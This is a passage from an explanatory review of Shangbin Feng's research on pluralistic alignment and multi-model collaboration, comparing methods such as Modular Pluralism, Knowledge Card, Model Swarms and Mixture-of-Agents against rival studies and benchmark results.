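| Gemma 7B, VITAL | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% |

On VITAL, prompting beat Modular Pluralism for all eight aligned models. According to the paper's text, the models alone also beat it in every case, but the paper's figures show exceptions, including Llama 3 8B. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching distributions of answers.

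The coverage measure favours long answers because each extra sentence is another chance to express a value. ChatGPT wrote an average of 11.6 sentences with prompting and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. Length may therefore explain part of the gap, but human judges and GPT-4 did not clearly prefer Modular Pluralism either.

The summaries were more of a problem than the comments. Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the values in VITAL, while the aligned models' final answers covered between 15% and 25%. So the large models left out around half or more of the values the community models supplied.

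The health topic may explain some of the weak results, but some of the difference between the studies may also come from how each group ran the system. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) reran Modular Pluralism on the original, general situations. With Llama 2 13B, they measured 22.2% coverage, well below the 29.4% that Feng's team had reported.

Zhong's team proposed an alternative, EthosAgents, in which a language model invents six personas for each question, such as a "public health steward" who values collective wellbeing, and writes a comment for each. EthosAgents reached 30.0% on the original test, clearly above the figure Zhong's team reported for Modular Pluralism but about equal to the one Feng reported. The comments also came from a newer model than Mistral-7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personas.

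In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) criticise the fixed pool of community models as costly and limited in coverage. Their system picks six relevant values from a list of 31 and adjusts the internal activity of an open model to produce a comment for each. It covered 30.3% of values on the original test, and they report the same 22.2% for Modular Pluralism. Shetty and Usman Naseem co-wrote all three of these studies, so the three findings against Modular Pluralism are not independent.

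A separate team, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), tried Modular Pluralism with a newer main model, Qwen3-14B, in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. This combination scored 39.2 on a test of how well answers match a list of reference perspectives, as did GPT-5.4 when prompted for several perspectives. The team also trained small models to work alone, rewarding them for covering more perspectives without repetition, and one with three billion weights scored 46.7.

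That small model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. Fu's team also used an adjusted version of OvertonBench, whose coverage measure rests on human judgments, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). On it, the small model scored 0.359, Modular Pluralism 0.389 and GPT-5.4 0.441. The community models beat one of the specially trained models but not a stronger general model with a suitable prompt. This comparison is weak evidence about the method itself, since GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-14B differ in much more than the help they received.

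Ordinary alignment may also interfere less with Overton pluralism than with distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the view that ordinary alignment and Overton pluralism are compatible, because longer chatbot answers typically already include several perspectives.

### Do the models represent communities?

Agreement with national surveys improved most for the United States, by 25.8%, and least for Nigeria, by 9.3%. The unaligned Llama 2 13B's distance from Nigerian answers increased from 0.274 to 0.296. Feng's team attributes the difference between countries to its corpora, which come mostly from American news and forums, and proposes adding models for the missing groups.

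Feng and his colleagues tested community models trained on text about the cultures of each continent. Adding the model for Asia reduced the distance between the system's answers and survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding the one for Africa reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. The fit for other countries stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a developer can extend the system without retraining the large model, though the gains are small and a single model represents Africa very coarsely.

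Combining the cultural models with the political ones raised ChatGPT's value coverage from 29.0% to 37.8% but worsened its results on the American survey, so a pool that improves coverage of values overall can make a model reflect one country less well.

Partisan news and Reddit posts probably cannot represent a community. News articles reflect the choices of journalists and editors, and Reddit posts come from people who like to argue online. Many people on the left or right neither write news nor argue online. In the paper's example about putting an injured animal out of its misery, none of the six comments rejects the idea outright. The large model itself added the objection that humans have no right to decide when an animal's life should end.

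A test in *VITAL* makes it less clear that the special training matters. The researchers replaced the six community models with ordinary copies of Mistral-7B, each told to play a role relevant to the question. The role-playing models' comments covered 44.2% of the values, compared with 47.8% for the trained models, and coverage rose to 49.4% with ten roles. Assigning roles therefore works almost as well as training on a community's text for listing relevant values. It may work less well for predicting what members of a community think, which this test did not measure.

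Coverage scores can't answer that question either. Fu and colleagues explain that a language model generated the perspectives in the Value Kaleidoscope data and people reviewed them afterwards. The survey tasks are better evidence because they use real people's answers. Wu and Bodhwani require a defined human population as the reference for Overton pluralism, so they list Modular Pluralism among the works on steering towards subgroups and matching countries, but not among those on Overton pluralism.

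Feng told the Allen School that he wants people to contribute data and models that reflect their own interests. That would give communities more control than they had in the 2024 system, for which researchers chose the corpora. But it would also make deciding whom to include harder. Feng's team warns that a hateful group could train a model on its own posts and try to add it to the pool. The team says anyone using the system should make sure no community model serves a malicious purpose, which leaves whoever runs the system to decide which communities are acceptable.

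## Why does Feng argue for many models instead of one, and do they work better?

Feng argues that a single model can't cover the range of data, skills and people in the world, and that a group of models built by different people could come closer. In his team's experiments such groups often beat their best member. But many ways of combining models make the results worse, and independent researchers have sometimes done better by asking one strong model the same question several times.

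### The argument against a single model

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue for using many models in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, a position paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in 2026. They say a single model underrepresents three things.

The first is data. Developers train a model on a snapshot of text that soon goes out of date and should leave out private and copyrighted documents. In that text, widely used languages and dialects crowd out rare ones. The second is skills. In November 2024, Gemini led one popular ranking, GPT-4o led another that emphasised question answering and mathematics, and a fine-tuned version of InternLM led on a set of language and algorithm problems. The leaders have changed since then, but the argument holds as long as different models are best at different things.

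The third is people, who hold different values, while a single model tends to reproduce the majority view in its training text. A single model is also developed by one team, usually at a large company, so most users have no say in how it is built. This part of the argument is closest to Feng's public statements about giving everyone a say in AI. In a later paper, his team describes the goal as systems "where no one has unilateral control over state-of-the-art AI".

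Feng and colleagues argue against relying on further training to close the best model's gaps, because retraining a very large model is expensive and fine-tuning it on one weakness can damage its other abilities. Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the query, can supply missing facts, but the model may not make full use of them. Companies also have little incentive to serve groups of people who bring in little profit.

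Some of these answers are stronger than others. A small specialised model also learns from a snapshot of data, so the point about data is mostly that a small model is cheaper to update. The point about control is harder to answer with better training, because a company could close every gap in its model and still make all the decisions.

The researchers concede that a future model might represent everyone well, and that communities could pool their data to train one model together. They reply that people already share finished models, with more than 1.2 million on the Hugging Face website in January 2025, while the companies able to run a joint project have commercial reasons to keep their work closed. They also admit that most people can't train a model, least of all those who are already underrepresented. They suggest a program that would take a few sentences of complaint from a user, gather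 data, and train and contribute a model for them. Whoever built that program would make many of the choices that the user was supposed to make.

### Four levels of collaboration

The position paper sorts methods by what the models exchange. At the API level, the system only chooses between models. A router sends each query to the model most likely to handle it well, or a cascade tries a small model first, then a larger one if the answer looks unreliable. At the text level, one model's output becomes part of another's input, as in Modular Pluralism. Methods at both levels work with black-box models.

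At the third level, the system combines the models' scores for each possible next word. It can also subtract scores, so if one model has learned to write toxic text, the words it favours become less likely. At the fourth level, developers combine the weights themselves, often into one new model. That model takes little compute to run, but the original models usually need the same internal structure, and it is hard to tell afterwards what each one contributed.

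### Models that supply knowledge or check answers

In *Knowledge Card*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 25 small models, each on a different body of text such as Wikipedia or news. These "knowledge cards" write background passages for a large model, and the passages first go through three filters. One keeps the passages most relevant to the query, and another shortens them so that several fit in the large model's input. The last scores each passage on whether the short version is faithful to the long one and whether documents found by a search support it. The system then samples from the highest-scoring passages instead of always taking the top ones, because a fact-checking program may not recognise recent facts.

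In the bottom-up version, all the cards generate passages for every query. In the top-down version, the system first prompts the large model to determine whether it needs more information, and consults one card at a time until the answer is no.

The large model was OpenAI's Codex, which has 175 billion weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best version raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 72.8%. Adding a single card with 1.3 billion weights, trained on news about the 2022 American midterm elections, raised Codex's share of exactly correct answers about the elections from 55.1% to as much as 87.5%. A retrieval system using the same news reached 52.1%. In the 88 races where the incumbent was not re-elected, Codex alone named the winner in 1, and the best version with the card did so in 77. However, when the questions offered two candidates to choose from, Codex alone scored 90.9% and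 the best version only 91.9%.

A card helps only if someone has trained one on the right subject, so a system also needs to detect when it has no reliable answer. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), Feng, Shi and colleagues used other models for this in two ways. In cooperation, a judge model reads three reviews of a proposed answer and decides whether to accept it. The reviews come from other models, or from the same model after it has written background notes on different kinds of knowledge. In competition, the model reads a passage supporting a different answer and answers the question again. The system does this for three alternative answers and abstains if the model changes its answer in most cases.

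One of the paper's examples is an accounting question about how much a company should report as a liability for utilities on June 30. The company paid its previous bill on June 1. It pays a $6,000 bill for May 16 to June 15 on July 1, and an $8,000 bill for June 16 to July 15 on August 1. The correct answer is $10,000, which is all of the $6,000 bill and half of the $8,000 bill. The model proposed $7,000.

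In cooperation with other models, one reviewer gave $6,000, another contradicted itself and the third supported $7,000. The judge rejected the answer, so the system abstained. In competition, the model received a passage arguing for $6,000 and switched to that figure, which counts towards abstaining. None of these replies contained the correct amount, but the method only has to detect that the proposed answer is unreliable. It can also reject a correct answer. When asked who kills Tony in *West Side Story*, the model correctly chose Chino, but two of the three reviewers gave Bernardo and the judge rejected the model's answer.

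The researchers tested three models on four datasets. They report that their methods decided whether to answer or abstain up to 19.3% more accurately than the strongest earlier method. In 9 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, one of their methods was also the most accurate on the questions it answered.

A method can raise its score on that second measure by withholding doubtful answers. With ChatGPT on MMLU, 94.7% of the answers that competition gave were correct, compared with 76.6% for a method that samples several answers from the same model and abstains when they disagree too much. But the paper's figures imply that competition answered only about 34% of the questions, while the simpler method answered about 80%. Competition withheld a correct answer on roughly 38% of all the questions. Its decisions to answer or abstain were right 60.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the simpler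 method, so it mainly suits uses where a wrong answer is much worse than none.

The team also asked about elections held in 2023, whose results were not supposed to be in the models' training data. The models abstained less often when the election was in Africa or Asia. A follow-up, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), by Feng, Shi and colleagues, addresses a related gap between languages. When a question is in a language with little training text, the system collects feedback in related languages on the proposed answer, which may add knowledge missing from the training text in the original language. The tests covered 26 languages besides English, seven of them with little training text.

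### Searching for better weights

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, adapted a search method from the 1990s, particle swarm optimisation, to language models. A model's weights can serve as the coordinates of a point in a very large space. The search starts with several fine-tuned models, scores each on a small set of examples, and moves them all through the space in search of better scores. Each step has two parts:

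v_new = [a·v + b(p − x) + c(g − x) − d(w − x)] / (a + b + c + d)

x_new = x + λ·v_new

Here x is the model's current position and v is its velocity, the direction and size of its last movement. The first term keeps some of that movement. The second pulls the model towards p, the best position it has found so far, and the third pulls it towards g, the best position any model has found. The last term pushes it away from w, the worst position found. Each of a, b, c and d is a fixed setting multiplied by a new random number between 0 and 1, so the search doesn't follow a predetermined path. The step length λ shrinks as the search goes on.

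Suppose a model had only one weight, currently 2, and a velocity of 1. Its own best position is 3, the group's best is 6 and the worst is 0. If a, b, c and d are equal, the new velocity is (1 + 1 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 2. With a step length of 0.5, the weight moves from 2 to 3. The system then scores the model at its new position and updates the best and worst positions if necessary. At the end it keeps only the best model found, so running the result takes no more compute than running one model.

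Feng and colleagues started with ten versions of Gemma-7B and used 200 examples per task. Their search outperformed 12 other ways of combining models on all nine datasets, by an average of 13.3% over the strongest alternative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 45.9%, and the next best method scored 35.4%. In nearly 90% of the searches, the winning model had not started out as the best. But the search takes a lot of computation. It moves 20 models for up to 50 rounds, so one task could require scoring 200,000 answers, not counting repeated searches with different settings.

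The researchers also report that ten different starting models beat ten copies of one model by 35.3%, which they present as evidence for diversity. But identical copies can't move under the update rule, because every difference between their positions is zero, so the comparison is partly between searching and not searching. The steady improvement from two to five to ten different models is better evidence.

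*Model Swarms* needs members with the same structure and produces one model. *Heterogeneous Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a system in which several models work on a query together, and it also searches for the best way to connect them. Text passes from model to model through a network without loops, and the last model gives the answer. The search alternates between two steps. The first tries different networks and moves towards those that score well. The second repeatedly places the models at random in the best network, rates each model by how well the system does when that model appears in it, and uses these ratings to adjust the models' weights.

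The system beat 15 other methods by an average of 18.5% over 12 tasks, although *Model Swarms* did slightly better on a set of graph problems. A few tasks account for much of that average. The median gain over the best other method on each task was about 8%. The largest gain, 75%, came from a test whose scores are consistent with seven correct answers out of 28, compared with four for the next best method.

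In a related method, Sparta Alignment, pairs of models compete to answer an instruction, the other models judge their answers, and all the models then learn to prefer the winning ones.

### How often collaboration helps

Studies of one method at a time are weak evidence about collaboration in general, because each paper chooses its own models and tasks. In *MoCo*, Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) put 26 methods into one software library and compared most of them on 11 datasets. They used two groups of models, three specialised ones and three general-purpose ones from different developers. Collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of the settings, with gains of up to 25.8%.

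In the other 39%, the best member alone did as well or better. In the specialised group, nine of the 24 methods in the main results, including both that combine output probabilities, scored lower on average than the best single model. Methods in which models revise their answers after reading each other's sometimes helped with mathematics but did badly on a safety test where the right response is often to refuse.

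The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the methods. The last column shows the approximate computation needed to answer a query, based on the paper's formulas for three models of equal size.

| Method | Specialised models | General models | Computation compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 54.9 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Routing by prompt | 55.8 | 64.9 | 1, plus the router |
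| Knowledge Card | 47.1 | 53.4 | 3 |
| Feedback between models | 41.5 | 47.5 | 3 or more |
| Heterogeneous Swarms | 56.3 | 66.2 | depends on the network |
| Sparta Alignment | 70.7 | 65.8 | 3 |
| Model Swarms | 72.9 | not possible | 1 |

More computation did not reliably produce better answers. Routing needed little computation and helped, while Knowledge Card and the feedback method, which is based on Feng's abstention paper, used at least three times as much as one model and did worse. *MoCo* uses a simplified Knowledge Card, in which the group's three models write the passages, so the result doesn't refute the original experiments. But it suggests that they depended on cards trained on the right subjects and on filters to check what the cards wrote.

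The two highest scores in the specialised group belong to Model Swarms and Sparta Alignment, which adjust their members' weights for the tasks, while the best single model gets no such training. Some of their advantage may come from the extra training rather than from collaboration. The original *Model Swarms* paper made a fairer comparison, with two standard ways of training a single model on preferences from the same 200 instructions. The swarm nearly tied with the better of the two methods on general preferences (62.1 to 61.7) and led more clearly when the goal was longer answers (77.0 to 68.2).

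### One good model, asked several times

Researchers outside Feng's group have questioned whether models that work together need to be different. In Mixture-of-Agents, a popular text-level method, several models answer a query and another model combines their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using different models consistently gave better results.

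Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the experiment with six answers from the best model instead of one answer from each of six models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with reference answers, the best model alone scored 53.1, the mixed group 59.1 and the repeated model 65.7. They found that results improved with the quality and variety of the answers, but that quality mattered more. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore lower the score.

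They found much the same with three models specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. When the same model combined the answers, combining several answers from the subject's specialist beat all 13 mixtures on each subject. The specialist scored 50.8% on code, against 47.0% for the best mixture, but led by only 0.1 points on general knowledge. In mathematics, the specialist scored 69.6% when it answered once, which was higher than its score with six combined answers and higher than any mixture's.

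Supporters of collaboration can reply that someone had to know which specialist to repeat. Sending mathematics questions to a mathematics model is routing, which Feng counts as collaboration. When Li and colleagues combined the three subjects into one test, two mixtures came out ahead, but by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. Supporters can also cite *MoCo*, which kept the number of models at eight and found that results improved as different models replaced copies. This answers the objection only if the copied model was the best of the eight, since Li's team repeated the strongest model.

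Another objection is that different models often make the same errors, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports. A model can't correct another model's mistakes if it shares them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in *MoCo*, where a trained router helped slightly with the specialised models but lowered the average for the general ones, possibly because their answers are so similar. Their remedy is to train models for what they add to a group, including skills the others lack. Combining models that give similar answers can still help, though. One method that ranks the general models' answers and merges the best raised the average from 58.2 to 69.4.

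General models also keep improving, which weakens the argument from skills the most. The general models in *MoCo* have only seven or eight billion weights each, so a group of them can beat its best member and still be far behind a leading commercial model. The position paper responds that collaboration reuses work that others have already paid for. Small models may also be useful alongside a large one. In the abstention paper, Feng's team argues that a few reviewer models with seven billion weights each add little to the cost of running a model with hundreds of billions. But the position paper acknowledges that companies have made little use of collaboration so far, perhaps because many methods require extra components such as routers.

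Better general models don't settle who decides what AI systems learn, and repeated answers from one company's model don't give anyone else a say. But letting more people contribute has risks. Research from 2026 found that malicious members lower the performance of a group of models. Membership can matter even without malice. When *MoCo* tested debate on mathematics problems, leaving out one of five models at a time, accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 87.2% depending on which model was missing.
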